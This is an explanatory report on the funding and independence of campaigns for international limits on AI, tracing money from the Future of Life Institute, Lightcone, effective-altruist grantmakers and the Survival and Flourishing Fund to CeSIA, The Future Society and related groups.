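# Who Funds Campaigns for International Limits on AI, and How Independent They Are

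## Campaigns for international limits on AI and the kinds of money behind them

Several organisations ask governments to agree to ban certain kinds or uses of artificial intelligence worldwide. The oldest of these campaigns concerns weapons and began in 2013; the others began in 2023 or later. Some are nonprofits with paid staff, some are coalitions, and some are little more than a short statement with many signatories. Critics ask who pays for the campaigns' staff, travel to United Nations meetings, polls and advertising, and whether those funders also decide what the campaigns demand.

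### Red lines and prohibitions

A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or use that campaigners want governments to forbid outright, whatever the benefit. One example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, is a ban on giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons. The ban would apply even if a machine could judge an incoming attack faster and more accurately than any officer.

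*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's website for AI policy, separates limits on what people may do with AI from limits on what an AI system itself may do. A limit on use forbids anyone to run an AI system for mass surveillance in public spaces, even if the system is capable of it. A limit on behaviour requires the developer to build an AI agent that will not track the neighbours even when its owner orders it to. Developers would have to demonstrate this before release, and the post acknowledges that they probably could not do so for many current language models. A strict red line on behaviour might therefore keep many existing products off the market, which makes it closer to a ban on a whole class of systems than it first appears.

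A prohibition campaign is an organised effort to have a kind of AI banned or halted. One example is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Because governments could then lift it, at least one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denies that it is a ban, "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and calls the text a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). In practice, though, nobody could build superintelligence until both conditions were met,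 and nobody has said who would certify that they were.

### The main campaigns

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 with staff in the United States and Europe, produced three of the best-known texts. In March 2023 it published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, which asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but the pause did not happen.

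FLI's Statement on Superintelligence followed on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) noted the odd mix of signatories, which includes the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. More than 71,000 people have signed, about 5,000 of them through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, sets out principles for keeping humans in charge of AI. FLI presented it as a definition of what a "pro-human" movement wants. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it. FLI lists the declaration among its recent projects on the same website as Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), a comment by the institute's executive director on that year's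 UN debate.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has other organisers. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) names three:

- the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a nonprofit in Paris;
- The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI policy;
- the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

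Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel laureate, announced the call at the UN on 22 September 2025. The organisers ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026, but do not insist on any particular ones. They give examples on their website, such as autonomous weapons and AI that copies itself without permission, and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They chose not to centre the text on human extinction because they judged that most heads of state and organisations would then refuse to sign.

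ControlAI, a nonprofit that focuses on legislators, wants to prohibit superintelligent AI. It defines this as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, while FLI's definition refers to cognitive tasks. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group's staff have briefed more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and that over 125 British lawmakers support the campaign.

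PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, relies largely on volunteers in local groups. It organises protests and wants a treaty to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can show that the systems are safe.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched publicly in 2013, wants a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Diplomats have discussed such weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres again urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

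### The Global Call's deadline

By early December 2026 governments had not agreed on red lines. The organisers had also outlined a more modest result for the end of the year, either a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers opening treaty talks. The declarations that governments signed in the autumn fall short of that too.

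The call with the widest support among heads of government was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appeared on 21 September with signatures from twenty countries and the European Commission. The leaders asked companies to test models before release, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution". They did not propose any bans. Three days later CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the Global Call's organisers, joined in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), a call to limit AI that improves itself. They welcomed the leaders' text and recalled the deadline, which was three months away, but they were still asking governments to open negotiations on international thresholds.

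In November, signatories to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten AI companies signed, but the United States and China did not, and the text sets no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). CeSIA complained that it was too weak. Two weeks later, Guterres gave a speech asking UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would be due in late 2027 and need not include any prohibitions.

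International red lines on AI have senior supporters, including Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, who called for them in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*. The main obstacle is the United States. Its government made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, but the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

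### Organisers, signatories and funders

A campaign's organisers run it, its signatories publicly endorse it, and its funders pay for it. People often confuse these three roles, which is easy to do with the Global Call.

More than 200 people and 70 organisations had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at its launch, and the count is now over 300 people and 90 organisations. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, the chief information security officer of Anthropic; the Chinese AI company Z.ai; and a group called Effective Altruism Sweden. Their signatures show that they agreed with the text, but are not evidence that an American AI company, China or the effective altruists paid for the campaign or are behind it. Signing also does not commit anyone to the organisers' wider views, since the website warns that its explanations may not match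 those of every signatory.

Knowing who organises the Global Call does not reveal who funds it either. CeSIA and The Future Society manage the campaign today, and the website no longer mentions the Berkeley centre in that role. The launch release describes both nonprofits as independent, without specifying of whom, and neither the release nor the website names a funder. The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, which someone had to pay for. A joint campaign like this usually has no accounts of its own and is paid for from the budgets of the organisations that run it, so the search for a funder has to begin with their donors. Even then the link may be indirect, because a general grant to CeSIA supports the Global Call only as part of everything CeSIA does.

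One organisation can also have several roles. FLI organised the Statement on Superintelligence, is listed as an endorser of a declaration that it counts as its own project, and gives grants to other organisations.

### Kinds of money

A funder's power over a campaign depends a good deal on the form of the funding, and most of all on who can cut off the money.

An endowment is a stock of assets that an organisation owns and uses to fund itself, either by spending the returns or by gradually selling the assets. The donor cannot take the money back. Only the organisation's board can cut the spending, though a fall in the markets can force it to, and a court or regulator can intervene if the board breaks the terms of the gift. Of the organisers covered here, FLI comes closest to having an endowment.

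Most nonprofits depend instead on grants from foundations. A foundation promises a sum for a fixed period, often one to three years, either for a named project or for the organisation's general work. It can withhold an instalment if the recipient breaks the conditions, but its main power is deciding whether to renew the grant. It can decline without making a threat or giving a reason, and a director whose largest grant ends next spring knows this without being told.

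In regranting, a donor gives money to an intermediary organisation that chooses or recommends the recipients, usually because its staff know the field better than the donor does. A campaign funded this way can lose its money if the intermediary chooses someone else or if the donor stops supporting the intermediary. The campaign may not know who the original donor is.

A donor-advised fund works in a similar way but leaves more of the choice with the donor. In the American version, a person gives money or shares to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends where the money should go. The sponsor legally owns the money and may refuse a recommendation, but rarely does. In practice, the donor can end the payments by no longer recommending them. The public record shows a grant from the sponsor and need not name the donor.

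Government grants come out of a ministry's budget, so a campaign can lose its funding if the minister lets the grant lapse, a new government changes its priorities, or parliament cuts the budget line. These grants are usually better documented in public records than private gifts. They are awkward for a campaign that wants a treaty, because the government funding it may also take part in the negotiations.

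A company can fund a campaign through donations, sponsorship or fees, and its managers can end the funding when they like. They may also have a commercial interest in the rule the campaign proposes, because it would bind their own firm or hinder a competitor.

An organisation funded by members' gifts is protected from any one rich patron, because its funding would stop only if thousands of small donors lost confidence at about the same time. But small gifts are expensive to collect, and depending on them gives the organisation a reason to take whatever positions keep its members giving.

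A single donation can involve several of these forms. For example, an engineer at an AI company might put shares into a donor-advised fund and recommend a gift to a regranting organisation, which then supports a campaign. The campaign can truthfully report a grant from a charity. An outsider would have to trace the money from the regranting organisation to the fund, then to the engineer, then to the shares, and public records might not identify even the fund.

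Much of the private money in this field comes from people connected with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It took shape around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity analysts in the United States, and first became known for comparing health charities by how much good each donation does. Some members later concluded that preventing catastrophes, including ones that AI might cause, could do more good, and EA donors now fund much of the work on AI risk. An EA-linked funder is a grantmaker that people from the movement founded, advise or staff. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Another, Longview Philanthropy, makes grants and advises wealthy donors. Taking a grant from an EA-linked funder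 does not make an organisation part of the movement, and many people who worry about AI have no connection to EA.

### Speaking for humanity

Chipmakers pay the dues that fund their trade association, which confirms its claim to speak for them. A legislator who meets the association's lobbyists knows whose interest they represent and can discount their arguments accordingly.

Campaigns for limits on AI claim to represent far more people. The Global Call's organisers want to prevent "universally unacceptable risks". When FLI launched its statement on superintelligence, its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether it approved. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said in the release, which Hardin wrote. The poll FLI published that day covered only the United States.

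Campaigns for international limits on AI say they speak for humanity, but the public neither elects them nor pays them dues. Their authority rests largely on the belief that they have no stake in the matter beyond the one everybody shares, and a donor with a private stake puts that belief in doubt. Such a campaign could lose much of its credibility if one company, one government or a small circle of donors turned out to provide most of its money, whereas a chipmakers' association loses none when a journalist reveals that chipmakers fund it. Because these campaigns have no electorate, a minister who wants to know whom they answer to will look first at their funders.

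## The Future of Life Institute's income, spending and grants

FLI has campaigned and made grants since its first full year. In 2015 it circulated an open letter on AI safety at a conference in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk donated $10 million for research that year. FLI awarded about $7 million of this to 37 projects in a first round. According to FLI's *Finances* web page, this was the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety.

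FLI itself was tiny. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which collects figures from FLI's annual tax returns (Form 990), shows total contributions of $2.1 million in 2015 and $3.3 million in 2016. Musk's $10 million must therefore either have come in instalments or have partly not been recorded in FLI's accounts.

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund were two other early donors. The fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has sat on FLI's board since its founding and has also given to FLI. Both organizations' early grants were small. FLI's yearly totals do not separate donors, but it received $13.3 million from all donors combined from 2015 to 2020, which limits how much any one of them could have given. In 2020 it received $482,000 and paid its officers nothing.

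### The Shiba Inu gift

The following year Vitalik Buterin gave FLI about fifty times as much as it had received in the previous six years combined. The gift was in Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began in 2020 as a joke and runs on Ethereum, the much larger cryptocurrency network Buterin co-founded. Shiba Inu's creators had sent him about half of all the tokens without his asking. In May 2021, after the price had soared, he gave away large blocks of them, including one to FLI.

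The donor of such a gift first transfers the tokens to a digital wallet that the charity controls. The charity records the gift at fair value, roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the quoted price that day. Before it can spend any of the gift, it must sell tokens on an exchange or through a dealer. Each large sale uses up the best offers and lowers the price for the next. If the charity receives less than the value it first recorded, it reports the difference as a loss.

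This explains why three different figures circulate for the same gift. FLI reported $665.8 million for 2021, the value of the tokens when it received them. It cashed out roughly $500 million, according to press reports. Buterin, who publicly broke with FLI in 2026, says he had expected it to get $10–25 million. That would have been a reasonable estimate for anyone who thought the market for a memecoin was too thin to absorb such large sales.

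FLI's return for 2021 reconciles the two larger figures. It shows contributions of $670.5 million from all donors and a net loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. If the whole loss came from the tokens, FLI's proceeds were:

$665.8 million − $123.6 million = $542.2 million

The Future of Life Institute spent $16.1 million in 2021 and had assets of $537.2 million at the end of the year. By the end of 2022 it held only $28,400 in digital assets, according to the financial statements it filed with the German parliament's lobby register, so the tokens were gone.

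FLI therefore raised more than twenty times the top of Buterin's range. It never had $665.8 million to spend, although that figure is sometimes described as its endowment.

### A family of organisations

FLI used some of the money to expand its research grants, beginning with a $25 million programme it announced in July 2021. In 2022, it gave away $372.7 million and lost $150.8 million on its investments. Its net assets fell from $537.1 million to $11.6 million that year.

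About half of the $372.7 million went to two new organisations that FLI had set up. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile for grant seekers compiled from tax returns, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Both grants belong to 2022, although Kindora dates them 2025. Cause IQ, another database of nonprofits, lists the Future of Life Foundation's grant under 2022, and Lightcone's own tax return, which the website Siviq republishes, shows the larger grant in the same year.

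Lightcone in effect holds the FLI group's savings. It had no employees in 2022, and all four of its directors also sat on FLI's board: Max Tegmark, FLI's president; Anthony Aguirre, its executive director; Mihaela Chita-Tegmark; and Tallinn. At the end of that year it owned $147.7 million. Most of this was in publicly traded securities, with $11.6 million in stakes in private companies and $6.5 million in hedge funds. The return gives a value for the private stakes but does not identify the companies, so readers cannot tell from it whether any are AI companies, which would interest FLI's critics.

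Kindora's list of American recipients does not show who received at least $170 million of the other half of the 2022 grants. Much of this money probably went abroad, because nonprofits report foreign grants by region on Form 990 without naming the recipients. One possible recipient is Future of Life Institute Europe, a grantmaking body in Geneva that Lightcone's return lists as a related organisation. This is only an inference from the gap in the figures, but if it is right, the family of organisations has considerably more in reserve than Lightcone's assets suggest.

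### The 2025 accounts

FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, according to its *Financial Statements* for that year, which an outside auditor signed in June 2026. This was more than two and a half times the 2024 figure in its *Audited Financial Statements*. The table shows spending in millions of dollars.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | 9.20 | 7.26 | 26.72 | 57.9% |
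| Marketing and communications | 0.96 | 1.86 | 5.79 | 12.5% |
| Payroll | 2.59 | 3.56 | 5.02 | 10.9% |
| Professional fees, contracts and awards | 2.76 | 3.52 | 6.46 | 14.0% |
| Travel and events | 0.49 | 0.85 | 1.72 | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 1.0% |
| Total | 16.32 | 17.40 | 46.19 | 100% |

FLI now spends more on marketing and communications, which its website calls "media and outreach", than on its own staff. This spending tripled in 2025 to $5.8 million, six times the 2023 figure. The pause letter came out in 2023, which suggests that FLI won worldwide attention on a small advertising budget. FLI does not break down the 2025 figure by campaign in its accounts, so it is unknown how much was spent promoting the Statement on Superintelligence, which came out that October.

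The marketing line may also leave out some publicity costs. FLI's 2024 return, republished by Siviq, lists a $1.1 million payment to Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, which an accountant could reasonably class as professional services rather than marketing. FLI spent much less on directly lobbying legislators. That spending rose from $89,000 in 2021 to $401,000 in 2024, when FLI could have spent $1 million on it before owing any tax.

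FLI took in $45.4 million in 2025, $0.8 million less than it spent. It says on its website that it "engaged in limited fundraising" and covered the difference from "our funds functioning as an endowment". A reader could easily conclude that donors paid for nearly everything and that reserves covered only the $0.8 million.

Reserves paid for nearly all of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) spending. Of the year's income, $45.2 million was a grant from Lightcone, which FLI discloses in a note on related parties. Another note reports that a single donor supplied 99% of its revenue. Donations from everyone else came to $36,821, less than a tenth of one per cent of what FLI spent, down from $86,620 the year before. FLI says on its website that it has received more than 1,800 donations since Musk's and that it continually seeks to diversify its funding, but according to its accounts it conducted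 no fundraising activities in 2025.

Nearly all of FLI's money therefore comes from one donor, although that donor, Lightcone, is a sister organisation. Buterin's gift funds Lightcone, and he cannot take it back. According to FLI, he also has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Lightcone's directors can cut off FLI's money, and Aguirre was still one of them in 2025.

FLI pays members of the board that oversees its money. In 2025 it paid $470,826 to a board member through the payroll and $333,185 in consulting fees to a board member for "various services". The tax return for 2024 shows that Aguirre earned $513,622 in salary and benefits from FLI, and that Tegmark earned $457,840 from a related organisation.

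### How long the reserves would last

FLI had $5.7 million in assets at the end of 2025, enough for about six weeks at that year's spending of $46.2 million. Lightcone's assets are a better guide to how long FLI could keep spending at that rate. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists $174.4 million, which appears to be the foundation's total assets, probably at the end of 2024. That would cover 3.8 years of FLI's spending. Lightcone paid out $45.2 million during 2025, which would leave $129.2 million, or enough for 2.8 years.

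Lightcone's assets seem to have grown between 2022 and 2024 despite its grants, so good returns may make the money last longer than estimated. But Lightcone also supports FLI's sister organisations. It has given about $8 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which offers free access to what it considers unbiased news. The missing $170 million from 2022 would add more than three and a half years if a related organisation still had all of it and was willing to spend it on FLI.

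FLI says its endowment provides "long-term stability". Lightcone alone could have supported FLI for about ten years at its 2023 and 2024 spending levels, but at the 2025 level the directors are using up the gift. FLI will need new donors around the end of the decade unless the directors cut the budget or have large reserves elsewhere. It has ruled out AI companies and governments as sources.

### Grants to other campaigners

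In 2022 FLI's largest grants went to related organisations. FLI has to report its dealings with such organisations in its accounts, and it mentions no grants to them in 2025, so that year's grants seem to have gone to outsiders. However, the accounts give only the total of $26.7 million, while the earlier tax returns and FLI's website list recipients and sums.

Two of the three bodies that launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines had received FLI money before it began. Kindora lists two grants to The Future Society, $120,000 for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act and $35,000 for advocacy for better AI governance. Neither is in FLI's return for 2024, so FLI must have made both before that year. In 2024 FLI gave $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university researchers, for its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. These grants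 total $520,000. FLI earmarked none of it for red lines, so the grants do not make FLI a funder of the Global Call, though they show that the organisers of the two campaigns knew each other and had prior financial ties.

The third organiser, CeSIA, is in Paris, so a grant to it would not appear by name in an American return. The same applies to ControlAI and PauseAI, which also began in Europe. FLI's direct grants to Europe totalled $331,550 in 2024, so no European campaign can have received more than that from FLI itself that year. A larger sum could have reached one through an American intermediary.

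Larger grants in 2024 went to organisations that want more oversight of AI but do not campaign for a particular ban. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and tries to shape policy, received $1.5 million, and the Federation of American Scientists received $750,000 to study AI's effect on global risks such as nuclear war. Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025) records a recommended grant of $250,000 to Encode, a youth group that lobbies for rules on AI. Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* describes FLI's support for a leadership project at The Elders, the group of former statesmen and stateswomen that Nelson Mandela founded, and for a programme at Tarbell that pays journalists to investigate harms from AI and lobbying by AI companies. The Tarbell grant means that some reporters who cover the AI industry's critics may be paid with those critics'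 money.

FLI has given some money to funders connected with effective altruism. Kindora lists $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy and $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for a fellowship programme in machine learning. The sums are trivial for both sides, but people usually assume that money flows the other way, from such funders to FLI.

The grants are hardest to trace when they pass through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds. In 2024 FLI sent it $2.5 million for Encode, Tarbell, The Elders and two other purposes, all listed in FLI's return. Lightcone gave less detail about the $10 million it put into a donor-advised fund there in 2022, reporting that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. Kindora lists two later payments from Lightcone to the same foundation, totaling $10.75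 million. FLI's directors have the main say over such a fund, but if it gave money to a campaign, the payment would not appear in FLI's return or Lightcone's.

### The endorsers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration

For a year before publishing its declaration in March 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for outreach to the kinds of groups that would endorse it. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists support for "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", a project at an institute that studies marriage and family life, and for Organized Intelligence, a faith-informed initiative in Utah. FLI's *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI* announced a separate programme, with a budget of up to $5 million, that offered grants of around $100,000 to $500,000 for reaching particular groups or organising the general public. The projects FLI chose included one that works with labour unions, one that mobilises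 German and Greek trade unions against the misuse of AI, and one called "Building Parent Power for AI Safety".

FLI's tax returns up to 2024 do not support the suspicion that it bought the coalition behind the declaration, which included unions and a Christian group. Kindora's list of FLI's grant recipients does not include the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders or Progressive Democrats of America. It also does not include Ekō, which ran the parallel petition for the Statement on Superintelligence. A grant to a group that works with unions would not be the same as a grant to a union, which has income from dues and its own reasons to worry about AI.

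FLI's returns up to 2024 cannot settle the matter, because they end more than a year before the declaration appeared. FLI announced its support for the family and faith projects on its website, so it did not hide that it was financing "pro-human" advocacy, but the page covers only some of the 2025 grants and omits the amounts. FLI's 2025 return is the document to check, because FLI has to name every American organisation to which it gave more than $5,000, although the return would not show a payment from a donor-advised fund.

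## Effective-altruist funders and the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which initiated the Global Call for AI Red Lines, has depended on a series of grants since it opened in 2024, whereas FLI can fund itself from a gift that nobody can take back. Three months after launching the Global Call at the UN, CeSIA was seeking $150,000 on a crowdfunding site.

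### CeSIA's search for money

EffiSciences, a French association, set up CeSIA in the spring of 2024. In an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, CeSIA said it needed about $338,000 for its first twelve months, mostly for salaries, and had raised $150,000. The appeal seems to have failed, because a would-be donor complained underneath it that the minimum was high and the deadline too short. CeSIA found money elsewhere and had eight employees by the end of the year.

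Most of the early funders CeSIA named have links to effective altruism. It thanked Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that directs donations to charities it considers effective. It also thanked "a recently established Swedish foundation" without naming it. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of CeSIA's training camps. CeSIA did not publish the amounts of these grants. Its chief operating officer, Florent Berthet, co-founded and ran the effective-altruist group EA France.

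In late 2025, CeSIA posted an appeal on Manifund, *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, for at least $150,000 and ideally $400,000. The smaller sum would cover a "diplomatic sprint" in the first half of 2026: two or three trips to UN missions in New York and Geneva, events at an AI summit in Delhi, a workshop with AI companies in Singapore, and advice from professional UN lobbyists. Manifund collects pledges only if a project reaches its minimum. Nine days before the 3 January 2026 deadline, CeSIA had received no pledges.

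The appeal was meant to support CeSIA until other funding arrived. Asked by Manifund what it had raised in the past year, CeSIA answered that Longview had recommended it on 9 December for $2 million over two years, and added: "This is only a recommendation, and we have not received any money yet." A campaign with twelve Nobel laureates among its signatories was therefore waiting for money from Longview's clients, and had found no donors on Manifund to support it in the meantime. The lack of donations on a specialist website at Christmas is weak evidence about what the wider public would give, but it does suggest that famous signatures do not bring in money by themselves.

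It is unclear whether any donor paid the $2 million. According to the grant table of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), SFF recommended CeSIA for a grant in 2026 of $145,000 from Jaan Tallinn, plus up to $53,000 if CeSIA raised matching funds. The full $198,000 is more than the minimum CeSIA had asked for. But SFF planned to announce its decisions in the autumn, after the G7 summit in June and the UN dialogue in July that CeSIA had wanted to prepare for. CeSIA was still campaigning in November, so it had found some funding. If Longview's clients paid the $2 million, they would be giving about $1 million a year, five times SFF's contribution and roughly three times CeSIA's first budget.

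CeSIA also told prospective donors that it had approached other like-minded groups active at the UN and that "they told us they won't work on red lines". It did not name the groups or give their reasons, and the claim helped its case by making CeSIA look hard to replace. If the claim is accurate, it is evidence against the idea that a group of funders has coordinated its grantees around a single demand.

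CeSIA planned to use the money to get the safety teams of leading AI companies to agree on common thresholds for when a model is too risky, a milder aim than the word "prohibition" suggests. The companies publish their own thresholds, which differ. CeSIA gave the example of how much a model speeds up AI research, where OpenAI's threshold was a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's was twofold. CeSIA also wanted regulators to adopt the common thresholds, starting with the EU's code of practice for AI models, which requires companies to define how much systemic risk they accept. It had held a pilot workshop with company staff in October 2024. If the companies refused, it would press regulators to set thresholds without them.

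CeSIA presented this to donors as "protection, not constraint, for responsible labs", because Anthropic and Google DeepMind would gain from rules that also bound less cautious rivals. Its proposed request to the G7 was also modest. Governments would commit to building the capacity for a coordinated slowdown, to be used only after an extreme warning sign or a crossed red line. A donor who followed Longview's advice would have been funding a red-lines campaign that hoped to set some of those lines with the companies they would bind.

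### How Longview and Coefficient Giving choose

Longview's staff investigate organisations and recommend them to wealthy clients, who decide whether to give. CeSIA could therefore report a $2 million recommendation while its balance was zero. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Longview also runs pooled funds, where its own grantmakers decide what to support. Longview reported that one of these, the Emerging Challenges Fund, raised $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. The amount recommended for CeSIA was more than the fund raised that year, so it almost certainly depended on one or a few large donors.

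Coefficient Giving is far bigger, and gave away around $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare. Dustin Moskovitz, who is its main donor with Cari Tuna, sits on its board, according to *Dustin Moskovitz*, a short biography published when the organisation was still called Open Philanthropy. Professional staff assess proposals in their own fields. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited applicants anywhere in the world to suggest projects that would reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and offered money for research and training programmes, among other things.

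Outsiders can only partly check where this money goes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety by adding up its published grants, and had no figure for any unpublished ones. A campaign that doesn't appear in Coefficient Giving's database may therefore still have received money from it.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

SFF allocates money, most of it Tallinn's, by a method called the S-Process ("S" for simulation). It differs from an ordinary grants committee in that nobody votes on an application. It works roughly like this:

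1. Organisations apply. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first win a "speculation grant", a smaller sum that SFF can pay out before the round ends.
2. The donor appoints evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders. They read applications, speak to applicants and write notes.
3. For each application, an evaluator draws a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be, given how much the applicant has already received.
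4. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue, and revise their curves.
5. The donor studies the notes and recordings of the discussions, then draws a similar curve for each evaluator, showing how much he wants to rely on that person's judgement.
6. A program hands out the budget in small amounts, such as $1,000. Each amount goes to the evaluator whom the donor currently values most, and from there to the applicant whom that evaluator currently values most. The program then updates the curves and repeats the step until the money is gone.
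7. The donor can adjust the results.

In the simplest case the curve is a straight line. If *a* is the value of the first dollar and *b* is the sum at which more money becomes useless, the value of the next dollar after *x* dollars is:

u(x) = a(1 − x/b)

An evaluator with $100,000 to allocate might assign a protest group *a* = 10 and *b* = $100,000, and a research group *a* = 6 and *b* = $300,000. The protest group gets the first $40,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6, the same as the research group's first. The program then divides the remaining $60,000 so that the next dollar is worth the same at either group. Each group ends up with $50,000, and its next dollar is worth 5.

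A colleague who thinks the protest group does harm can give it nothing and try to change her mind, but he cannot take away her $50,000. The method therefore favours applicants whom a few people admire over those whom everyone finds acceptable, which matters for groups that want to ban something.

The 2025 round, for example, had twelve evaluators, six on a main track and three each on fairness and freedom tracks, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. SFF also added an artificial evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone's. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, received a recommendation of $1,607,000. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the freedom track, $46,000 from the main track, and nothing from the fairness track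 or the artificial evaluator. The Future Society's recommendation of $336,000 came entirely from the freedom track. Both organisations would probably have received much less if SFF had distributed the whole budget by averaging the evaluators' opinions.

Three people, one of them anonymous, accounted for nearly all of MIRI's money. One of the other two, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, had received an unconditional gift of $200,000 from Tallinn the year before. The main track's evaluators included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI. Under SFF's rules in at least one earlier round, evaluators could not fund a group in which they had declared a conflict of interest, and could join the discussion of it only to answer questions. If SFF applied the same rule in 2025, the $46,000 came from Bourgon's and Soares's fellow evaluators. The field is small enough that grantees often judge other grantees,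 and evaluators who recuse themselves may still leave the decision to people who know and like them.

Tallinn also keeps more control over the grants than the word "panel" implies. He decides how much weight to give each evaluator and can change the final sums. He also publishes priorities to guide the evaluators, though they may depart from these. He is not neutral on bans, since he sits on the board of FLI, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence.

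The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.3 million in 2025. It expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in the main round of 2026. The total came to $63.6 million, largely because of a second donor. When SFF announced the round, it named only Tallinn as the funder, but its grant table now credits many of the grants jointly to Tallinn and Moskovitz. The sums listed for Moskovitz add up to about $29 million, or 46% of the total.

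### The Future Society and the Berkeley centre

SFF's grant table shows how much it has recommended for each organisation since 2019. The sums below are in thousands of dollars. They include matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere, and contributions that other donors made through the same rounds.

| | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
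| Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2,343 | 631 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,974 |
| The Future Society | 281 | 376 | 97 | 336 | 469 | 1,559 |
| CeSIA | 0 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 198 | 246 |
| MIRI | 883 | 0 | 54 | 1,607 | 0 | 2,544 |
| PauseAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,535 | 1,535 |
| ControlAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Future Society is the most consistent recipient, with funding every year since 2022. Its 2026 recommendation is $42,000 from Tallinn, up to $150,000 more from him in matching funds, and $277,000 from Moskovitz. SFF describes all these recent grants as general support, so the table does not show how much of the money reached the Global Call.

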